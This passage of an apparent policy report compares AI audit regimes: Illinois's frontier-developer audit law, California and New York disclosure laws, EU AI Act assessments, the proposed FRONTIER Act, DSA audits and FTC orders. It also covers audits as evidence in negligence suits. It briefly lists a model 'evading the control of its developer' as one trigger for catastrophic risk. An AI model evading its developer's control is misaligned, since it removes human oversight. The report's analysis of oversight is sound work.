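California regulates AI auditors through SB 813 and AB 1405, but it doesn't require any developer to hire one. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that the state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law regulating AI developers. The bill passed 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

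The European Union's AI Act requires checks on many more kinds of system, though the system's maker usually does them. The proposed FRONTIER Act would replace the Illinois audit with a federal one.

### Who has to have an audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations as other state laws, counting later fine-tuning. It requires audits only of "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenues, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer that spends billions on training but has combined revenues below that amount is exempt, however dangerous its models are.

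The Act deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight
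- evaded the control of its developer or user

The example of criminals using a frontier model to attack a hospital falls outside this definition because only one patient was hurt and people were directing the model. An Illinois auditor could therefore give a developer a clean report without examining its safeguards against ordinary cybercrime.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

Law firms have described the audit in different ways. DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, while Levi and colleagues describe an audit of the developer's compliance. The enacted text supports Levi and colleagues. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, under which a large frontier developer must:

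- publish a frontier AI framework, keep to it and review it every year
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release, including summaries of its risk assessments
- send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance

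The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model. If the developer promises in its framework to run a biology test before each release, the auditor must find out whether the developer ran it. The auditor might want to rerun the test but doesn't have to. The duties to report accidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections of the Act, so the audit doesn't cover them unless the developer has repeated them in its framework.

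The Act also lets developers decide what to promise. A framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and internal use, but the Act sets no thresholds. A developer that promised extra safeguards for any model scoring at least 70% on a biology test could raise the figure to 90%, publish the change with a justification within 30 days, and still pass its next audit.

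The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028. Most of the Act takes effect a year earlier (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Because the two duties start together, the first auditors will have only a short record to examine. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first public report may not appear until 2029.

### Independence and access

Under Illinois law, the developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent, have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. Illinois does not license auditors, inspect their work or expressly stop them from selling consulting to the developers they audit. These protections are weaker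 than those American law gives investors in public companies.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. Those materials probably include test logs and release records. The Act doesn't mention staff interviews or access to the models, so an auditor who wants either should get it into the contract.

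Developers may also impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and forbidding copying or even note-taking. There is good reason for such rules when a file explains how to get past the developer's safeguards. But if the developer bans notes altogether, the auditor will have trouble supporting a critical finding, and nobody will be able to check the auditor's work later.

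### Who sees which version of the report

The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. The auditor must list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose conflicts of interest, explain the methods, and sign the report.

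Only the developer is guaranteed to receive the full report, and it must keep a copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act. The developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

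State officials can ask for access to the report, but again only "with redactions". A different clause exempts any *unredacted* audit report that officials hold from public-records requests. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit, but gave them no right to demand it. This seems to be the Act's most serious weakness, because Illinois officials could easily be left, like public readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, with a conclusion they can't check.

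### Penalties and private lawsuits

A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or fails to publish a required document risks a civil penalty, capped at $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, a moderately thorough (AAL-2) audit would cost at least as much as the first fine. A developer that cared only about money might therefore skip the audit and pay the fine, though the higher penalty for later violations would soon make this less attractive.

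People harmed by a model can't sue for a violation of the Act, but the Act doesn't affect their existing legal rights, so they could still sue for negligence.

### Disclosure without audits in California and New York

DLA Piper finds the laws of California, New York and Illinois very similar apart from the audit requirement. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise groups them as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, a deadline Illinois copied.

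Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither of the other two states requires a comparable audit. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement before the final vote. The law still requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but it doesn't require them to use any.

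Suppose a developer promises to run a biology test before every release, then skips one. That would break the law in all three states once their framework duties apply. In California and New York, officials would probably find out only if an employee told them or the developer's own report on the model revealed it. In Illinois, an auditor comparing the list of releases with the test logs should notice the missing test.

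### The EU's conformity assessments

Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. This is called a conformity assessment. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

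Press reports often suggest that every high-risk system needs an outside audit. Most don't:

| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, migration, courts and most police work | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance | The provider, if it fully applies official European standards; otherwise an outside body |
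| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Usually the outside body that assesses the product |

The outside bodies, called notified bodies, are mostly private testing and certification firms that a national government has approved. For biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public regulator does the job instead.

The vendor of a hiring tool will therefore assess itself. It has to:

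1. check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements
2. examine the tool's technical documentation to judge whether the tool complies
3. check that the way it designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match that documentation
4. sign a declaration of conformity, put the CE mark on the product and register it in an EU database

The vendor must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If the tool keeps learning after sale, changes that the vendor planned for and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

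A notified body reviews the quality system and the documentation, and carries out periodic audits. It can also examine the training data and order further tests. It can get access to the trained model's parameters, but only after it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking compliance.

An employer that buys a hiring tool with a CE mark can't assume that an outsider has tested it. The mark also doesn't mean that the tool meets the four-fifths rule, because the Act requires vendors to check their data for bias but sets no limit on differences in selection rates. The vendor must keep its documentation for ten years and give it to regulators who ask, but rejected applicants have no general right to see it.

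The preamble to the Act defends self-assessment as suitable for an initial phase because existing certifiers' experience is in product safety. That is a fair argument while auditors are scarce. The European Commission can later require outside assessment of hiring tools and the other self-assessed systems without a new law, but it must first consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

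### What the missing standards change

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies can choose not to use the standard, but they must then show compliance some other way.

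The standards bodies' delay affects providers differently. The maker of a biometric system can't assess its own system without standards to apply, so it will need a notified body. The vendor of a hiring tool can still assess its own product, but it will have to decide for itself what phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" mean, and will be tempted to interpret them generously.

The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026. The rules for hiring tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, nobody has to carry out a conformity assessment of a hiring tool under the Act. The date for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

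### How the EU checks frontier models

General-purpose models have separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025. The strictest are for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

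The Act doesn't require these providers to use outside evaluators, but the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to use them alongside their own testing. A provider can skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception could become a loophole. Few organisations can do the work, so a provider that offered little time or poor access might well find none willing to do it.

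Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. The evaluators have a narrower job than the auditors in Illinois. They test the model for systemic risks, and the European Commission's AI Office decides whether the provider has obeyed the law.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, and if those aren't enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can require the provider to give access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever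 is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, roughly a hundred times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

European officials have the legal power to inspect a frontier model itself, while Illinois officials have a right only to a redacted report about the company. But Illinois will get a report every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The EU's AI Office has to decide when to inspect a model, and it needs staff with the expertise to do so.

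### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. Congress had not passed it by early December. The last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

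The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of check. One is an annual compliance audit, worded much like the one in Illinois's law. It would apply to frontier developers that, over the past three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The lower revenue threshold would cover some young companies that Illinois's law does not, although a laboratory with no revenue would still be exempt.

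The federal auditor would judge whether the developer had followed its own framework, but the framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The auditor could use the company's staff and systems as well as its documents. As in Illinois, the developer would send officials a redacted report. The bill would also require the developer to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, which would seem to include the audit.

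Under the other, more ambitious check, developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, and would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. Officials could see the full report and the evidence behind it on request. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

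The bill defines safeguards as "adequate" if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring benefits worth $50 billion and thinks the catastrophe it might cause would do $10 trillion of damage. On a simple calculation, the model passes only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 200 ($50 billion / $10 trillion). Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000, so two honest IVOs could easily reach opposite answers. The definition does at least require the IVO to judge whether the developer's promises are good enough, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do.

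The bill gives IVOs a strong reason to be careful, because they would lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored their advice. But it removes another reason by making them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by those models, except where a victim could prove by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. This immunity might persuade more organisations to do the work, but victims could not recover damages from an IVO that was merely negligent.

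### Support, opposition and the effect on state law

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The draft also covered subjects such as workforce development and cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). It already included IVOs, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* says the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed them. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too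 little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The FRONTIER Act won over some doubters. Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute that promotes frontier AI audits, had concerns about the first draft but called the new bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Purser praised its auditing provisions and narrower limits on the states, but still wanted changes. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation also supports the bill because Congress would license organisations (IVOs) to judge developers' frameworks instead of writing technical standards into law, where they would soon go out of date. However, a developer could look for the IVO with the easiest methods, and the Under Secretary would have to prevent this by refusing licences to applicants with weak plans.

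The clause would still bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, third-party audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act as the kind of law the clause is aimed at. Unlike the three-year ban in the draft, this ban has no end date.

States could still regulate the companies that use AI, so New York City's hiring-audit law should survive. California's rules for auditors might too, since they mostly bind the auditors. State attorneys general could choose to receive federal reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

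The ban on state obligations would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. In California, where developers already have to publish frameworks, this gap could leave them with no such duty for a year. Congress could fix this by delaying the ban until the federal duties begin.

Congress doesn't need to override the states to prevent duplicate audits, which supporters of federal rules reasonably complain about. The Illinois Act already lets a developer comply by following a federal law if the state finds that law's audit and reporting requirements at least substantially equivalent to its own. The case for overriding the states is stronger if they start requiring conflicting audits.

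### Vietnam and Virginia

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, resembles the EU's. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use. An approved outside body must certify the systems on a government list. Providers of other high-risk systems can do the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether to license AI auditors.

### The laws compared

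| Law | Who or what is audited | Against what | By whom | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Their own frameworks and the Act's disclosure duties | An auditor the developer chooses | Developer: full report. State and public: redacted report |
| California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | No audit criteria | Nobody | The public sees developers' own reports |
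| EU AI Act: hiring tools and most other stand-alone high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The system and its provider's quality management | The Act's requirements | The provider | Regulators, on request |
| EU AI Act: biometric systems that don't fully apply the standards, from December 2027 | The same | The same | A notified body or public regulator | The provider and regulators |
| EU AI Act: AI in medical devices and similar products, from August 2028 | The product, including its AI | Product law and the Act's requirements | Usually a notified body | The provider and regulators |
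| EU code of practice, for companies that sign | The most capable general-purpose models | Systemic risks (an evaluation, with no verdict on compliance) | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | The provider and the AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Large frontier developers | Their own frameworks | An auditor the developer chooses | Public: redacted report. Under Secretary: apparently the full report |
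| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (bill) | Very large frontier developers | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | A licensed IVO the developer chooses | Public: redacted report. Federal officials: full report |
| Vietnam's AI law | High-risk systems | The law's requirements | An approved body for listed systems; otherwise the provider or a body it hires | The provider and regulators |

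## What must a company do when an audit finds a problem?

A law can require a company to have an audit without requiring it to fix what the auditor finds. Under New York City's hiring-audit law, an employer whose tool advances women at 73% of the men's rate has to publish that figure, but it can keep using the tool. Discrimination law might stop the employer, but only if someone brings a separate case.

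The EU's Digital Services Act ties findings to repairs more closely by setting out the steps to take when an audit finds a problem. Companies have published two full rounds of audits under the Act, and a third is under way.

### From risk assessment to response

The Act's strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most are social networks, shops and other websites. Auditors examine their recommendation algorithms and how they carry out more ordinary duties, such as answering complaints. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company, and the auditor must finish the first report within a year of that start, so ChatGPT's should be ready by about December 2027.

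The text of the Act published by the Council of the EU sets out the following steps:

1. *Risk assessment.* At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, the company assesses the "systemic risks" of its service. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children.
2. *Mitigation.* The company takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, such as changing a recommendation algorithm.
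3. *Audit.* At least once a year, the company pays an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with these duties and the Act's others. Under Article 37, the company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer questions.
4. *Opinion.* The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".
5. *Recommendations.* Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timeframe for them.
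6. *Implementation report.* Within a month of receiving the recommendations, the company sets out how it will carry them out. If it rejects one, it must justify this and describe anything it has done instead.

The company later publishes both reports, without confidential information. It must respond to the auditor's recommendations but does not have to follow them. A company that rejects a recommendation and gives its reasons has met this duty, but the Commission decides whether it is breaking the rule that the auditor was checking.

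### Why most of the opinions are negative

In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, 16 of 19 services received a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). (Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 because it includes partly unfavourable opinions.) In the second round, 19 of 23 opinions were negative. The video-chat site Stripchat got the only fully positive opinion.

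These figures sound worse than they are, because a single failure is enough to make an audit opinion negative. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), auditors reach a separate conclusion on each duty, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. In the second round, only 6% of the separate conclusions were negative, down from 11% in the first. If a platform had 50 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, its chance of a negative overall opinion would be 95% (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). The overall opinion therefore gives readers very little information, and the separate conclusions are more useful.

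Here are KPMG's second-round figures for four duties:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to contest it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Publish complete figures on content moderation | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

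Auditors were much harsher about late notifications than about risks to children or elections, probably because lateness is easier to measure. An auditor can check the platform's logs to see when it sent a notification, but has to use judgment to decide whether the platform did enough to protect an election.

The Commission's rules also tell auditors to base their criteria on the company's own benchmarks. If a company meets its benchmarks but the auditor criticizes them, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments". The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts the publication of some of these benchmarks among the few useful disclosures in the first round of audits.

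Auditors' recommendations on systemic risk have often been vague. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, gives the example of the duty to assess risks before launching an important feature. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to make these assessments, but none named a feature that the company should have assessed. Naming one would have required the auditor to decide what counts as important.

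### What companies did with the recommendations

Companies seem to have fixed some of the clearer problems. In the first round of audits, 13% to 25% of conclusions about recommendation algorithms were negative, depending on the rule. In the second round, none were. But the share of negative conclusions about notifying people who report illegal content rose from 15% to 43%, and KPMG found little evidence that companies' short-term corrections to their moderation systems would last. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that audits work.

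X gave the clearest refusal when it declined to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk from its first auditor, FTI Consulting. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found, for example, that X claimed to have assessed the risks of its data practices but couldn't produce the assessment. X defended its refusal by arguing that the Commission was already investigating the same duties and might come to disagree with FTI.

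X then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group of audit firms that advises its members, in many cases, to withhold a conclusion on any duty the Commission is investigating. BDO did so, and X had no negative conclusions on individual duties in the second round. Some of the apparent improvement between the rounds may therefore come from the change of auditor. This looks like a case of "audit capture", in which companies use their market power against auditors. Hartmann and colleagues had relayed other scholars' warnings about it.

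The audit firms say they withhold conclusions because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The first reason is fair, but an auditor can always say what evidence a conclusion rests on. If auditors withhold conclusions during investigations that last for years, they will provide the fewest conclusions about the companies that most need checking.

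FTI has remained strict. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the third round, which was still incomplete on 1 December. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row because the site refuses to verify the age of all its visitors. Pornhub replies that verification would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. The Act lets Pornhub make this argument and gives FTI no way to overrule it.

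### Whether the Commission uses the audits

The Commission can overrule a company, demand information from it or its auditor, inspect premises, require access to algorithms and order emergency measures. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, and up to 1% for misleading answers.

The Commission's enforcement so far doesn't appear to depend on audits. Albert explains that its fines rest on its own legal findings, and that audits are at most part of the background. According to KPMG, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information by January 2026, and the answers led to 15 investigations. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, before any auditor had reported. Two years later, it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, while the investigation into systemic risk continued.

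The AliExpress case shows how little an audit can contribute to enforcement. In the first round of audits, the company's auditor gave no opinion on its main duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, because the Commission was investigating them. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million over those duties, the largest fine under the Act (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). Another shopping site, Temu, had published no audit report by December 2025, and the Commission still fined it €200 million in 2026.

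If the Commission finds that a company has breached the systemic-risk rules, the company must submit an action plan that includes an independent audit of the repairs. The plan must name the auditor, the method and the timing. AliExpress had until 20 October to submit its plan. A board of national regulators then has a month to comment and the Commission another month to decide, so a decision should come by about 20 December. This audit matters more than the annual one and will have a much clearer purpose, because the auditor will be checking specific repairs that the Commission has approved.

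### The AI Act's duty to correct

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately if the provider has reason to think that it breaks the Act's requirements. An audit finding or a customer's complaint could give the provider that reason. The provider must also tell those who use the system, such as employers in the case of a hiring tool. These duties will apply to hiring tools from December 2027.

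The vendor must also report serious incidents to regulators, normally within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a tool's unlawful rejection of women could qualify. The vendor must inform the authorities before altering the tool in a way that might hide the cause of the incident.

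The main weakness is that the vendor is usually the first to judge its own product. Since the Act sets no limit on differences in selection rates, a vendor could decide that an impact ratio of 0.73 needs no correction. A regulator can disagree, set a deadline for fixing the tool, and ban or recall it if the vendor misses the deadline.

Findings have more force when an outside certifier makes them, as with some biometric systems. If the certifier finds that a system no longer complies, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the system's certificate unless the provider fixes the fault by a deadline the certifier sets. Auditors under the Digital Services Act have no comparable power.

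### Recommendations in Illinois

The Illinois auditor's report must include any recommendations for improving compliance, but the Illinois General Assembly's audit provisions don't require the developer to adopt or respond to them.

The developer must still obey the underlying requirement. If it skips a biology test promised in its framework, the state can seek a penalty for the missing test, but not for rejecting the auditor's advice on how to avoid missing another. Illinois could copy the EU's one-month deadline for a written response to the auditor's recommendations. This would be a small burden on developers, and officials would at least learn which recommendations developers had rejected and why.

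### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and many of these companies settle by accepting an order. The order can specify what the company must fix, and a company that breaks it faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's complaint of December 2023, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. False matches led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. Even a basic audit would have caught the problem with one person's entry in the database, which produced more than 900 alerts in less than a week, in over 130 stores in cities as far apart as New York and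 Los Angeles.

The settlement had several parts:

- Rite Aid could not use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years.
- It had to delete the photos it had collected, along with any models or algorithms developed from them.
- It had to test any other automated biometric surveillance system before using it and regularly afterwards, and stop using it if it couldn't control the risks.
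- It had to get outside assessments of its information security.

Outside assessors would have checked how well Rite Aid protected its data, while Rite Aid itself would have tested for the false matches that had hurt its customers. The arrangement was never tried for long, because Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025.

The FTC has ordered companies to delete models mostly in cases where the companies obtained the training data improperly. In 2021, for example, it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built from its users' pictures. Deletion is a much harsher remedy for a frontier model. Developers can't reliably remove the influence of a few improper files from a trained model, so they might have to delete a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An order to restrict or retrain the model would often be more proportionate.

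The FTC is now investigating frontier developers. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed subpoenas over possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean the agency has found a violation. But a developer that publishes safety promises and breaks them may have deceived its customers, and an audit that documented the broken promise would save the FTC a lot of work.

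### What makes a finding actionable

"The company should strengthen its bias controls" is a finding that nobody can be blamed for ignoring. A useful finding names the person responsible, states how serious the problem is, and sets a deadline, a retest and a consequence for inaction. Here is how an auditor and a company might agree to handle two of the problems described earlier:

| | Hiring tool | Frontier developer |
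|---|---|---|
| Finding | The tool marks down career breaks, and women's impact ratio is 0.73 | The model scores 74% on a biology test with its refusals off; the framework requires extra safeguards at 70% |
| Owner | The head of recruitment, who can switch the tool off | An executive who can withdraw the model |
| Severity | High: 32 more women would have advanced at the men's rate | Critical: customers are already using the model without the safeguards |
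| Deadline | Stop automatic rejections today; correct the scoring within 30 days | Restrict biology answers today; add the full safeguards within 30 days |
| Retest | The auditor reruns the old applications, then checks new ones | People who didn't build the safeguards try to defeat them |
| If the owner misses the deadline | The employer stops using the tool | The company withdraws the model, and the auditor tells the board |

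The owner needs enough authority to make the repair. An engineer can change how the tool scores career breaks but probably can't stop recruiters from using it in the meantime. The auditor shouldn't be the owner, because it would have to judge its own work at the retest.

Severity ratings keep small problems from distracting a company from large ones. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform gets the same negative overall opinion for sending notifications late as for failing to protect children, so a manager who sees only that opinion can't tell which problem to fix first.

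A hiring tool that hasn't been fixed can easily pass a retest by chance. Suppose the vendor changes nothing, and the tool still selects 30% of men and 22% of women on average. Among the next 250 applicants, of whom 150 are men, the women's impact ratio would exceed 0.8 about 35% of the time, and the tool would pass. Rerunning the original 1,000 applications avoids this problem, because the applicants are the same and any consistent change must come from the tool. But the vendor could adjust the tool to do well on those particular applications, so the auditor needs new ones too.

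The consequence works best if it is automatic. For example, the employer's contract with the vendor could require the employer to stop using the tool on the 31st day unless the auditor has confirmed the repair. Anyone who wanted to keep a faulty tool running would then have to request an extension and give written reasons. Without such a clause, the tool stays in use until someone acts to stop it.

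## How do audit findings count in court?

If a company ignores an audit finding and someone is later hurt, that person's lawyers can usually demand the audit report in the United States during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. They might use it to show that the company knew of a danger, that it took too little care, that its product was defective or discriminatory, or that its public statements were false.

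Suppose an auditor tells a developer in March that its medical chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses, and a patient follows such a recommendation in June. The report is good evidence that the developer had a warning. It is harder to use the report to prove that the chatbot was dangerous, because American courts restrict hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as evidence that they are true. The patient may need the auditor to testify or an expert to repeat the tests. Both are much easier if the auditor kept the prompts, the logs and the exact version of the model.

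### Knowledge and reasonable care

To win a negligence case, the patient has to show that the developer fell below the standard of care. Courts don't usually expect a company to guard against dangers nobody could have foreseen. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), courts may struggle to apply this idea to AI systems, which can behave in ways their developers never expected. But once an auditor has described a failure, the developer can hardly call it unforeseeable.

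The patient must also show that the developer should have done more about the danger. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this. A defendant is negligent if it declined a precaution whose burden (B) was less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose the auditor found that the chatbot fails in 1 of 10,000 uses and that each failure costs $500,000 on average. The expected harm is $500,000 / 10,000, or $50 a use. The developer could have had a second model check every answer for $10 a use, but declined. If the check would have caught nearly every failure, the developer saved $10 by exposing patients to $50 of expected harm, so it was negligent under the formula.

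The audit provides an estimate of the failure rate from before the injury. Without it, the patient's experts would have to estimate the rate years later, and the developer could say it had no idea the rate was so high. If the auditor also recommended the check, the developer's refusal shows that it knew about the precaution and chose not to take it. In many states, a conscious disregard for safety can also lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

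The auditor's estimate doesn't have to be precise. If the auditor found 5 failures in 50,000 tests, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 failures per 10,000 uses. The expected harm is then between $16 and $117 per use, and even the low end is more than $10.

An audit can also help the developer. If the check had cost $80 per use, the formula would favour the developer, and a comparison written at the time would show that the company had taken the finding seriously. The developer might still lose, because juries seldom apply the formula directly and may dislike a company that weighed injuries against money.

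The formula is much less useful for catastrophic risks, because nobody can estimate P well. A court would probably pay more attention to what other developers do and what experts recommend. Audits can reveal practices that companies don't publish, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) predicts that courts will consider these practices. Professionals must also meet the standard of a prudent expert in their field, as *Operational Agency* (2026) points out, so a frontier developer can't excuse itself by saying that an ordinary software company would have missed the problem.

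A company can be held liable even if it followed common practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most tugs had no such radios, but the court held the owners responsible because radios were cheap and obviously useful. *Catastrophic Liability* applies this reasoning to the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and concludes that many AI companies already appear to be in breach of a duty of care. That conclusion goes too far, because a court could treat the framework as a guide to reasonable care but would still have to decide which parts a particular company should have followed.

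### What causation still requires

Proving that the developer was careless is not enough. The patient must show that the chatbot gave the dangerous advice, that following it caused the injury, and that the precaution would probably have prevented it. In civil cases "probably" means more likely than not, so the effectiveness of the $10 check matters:

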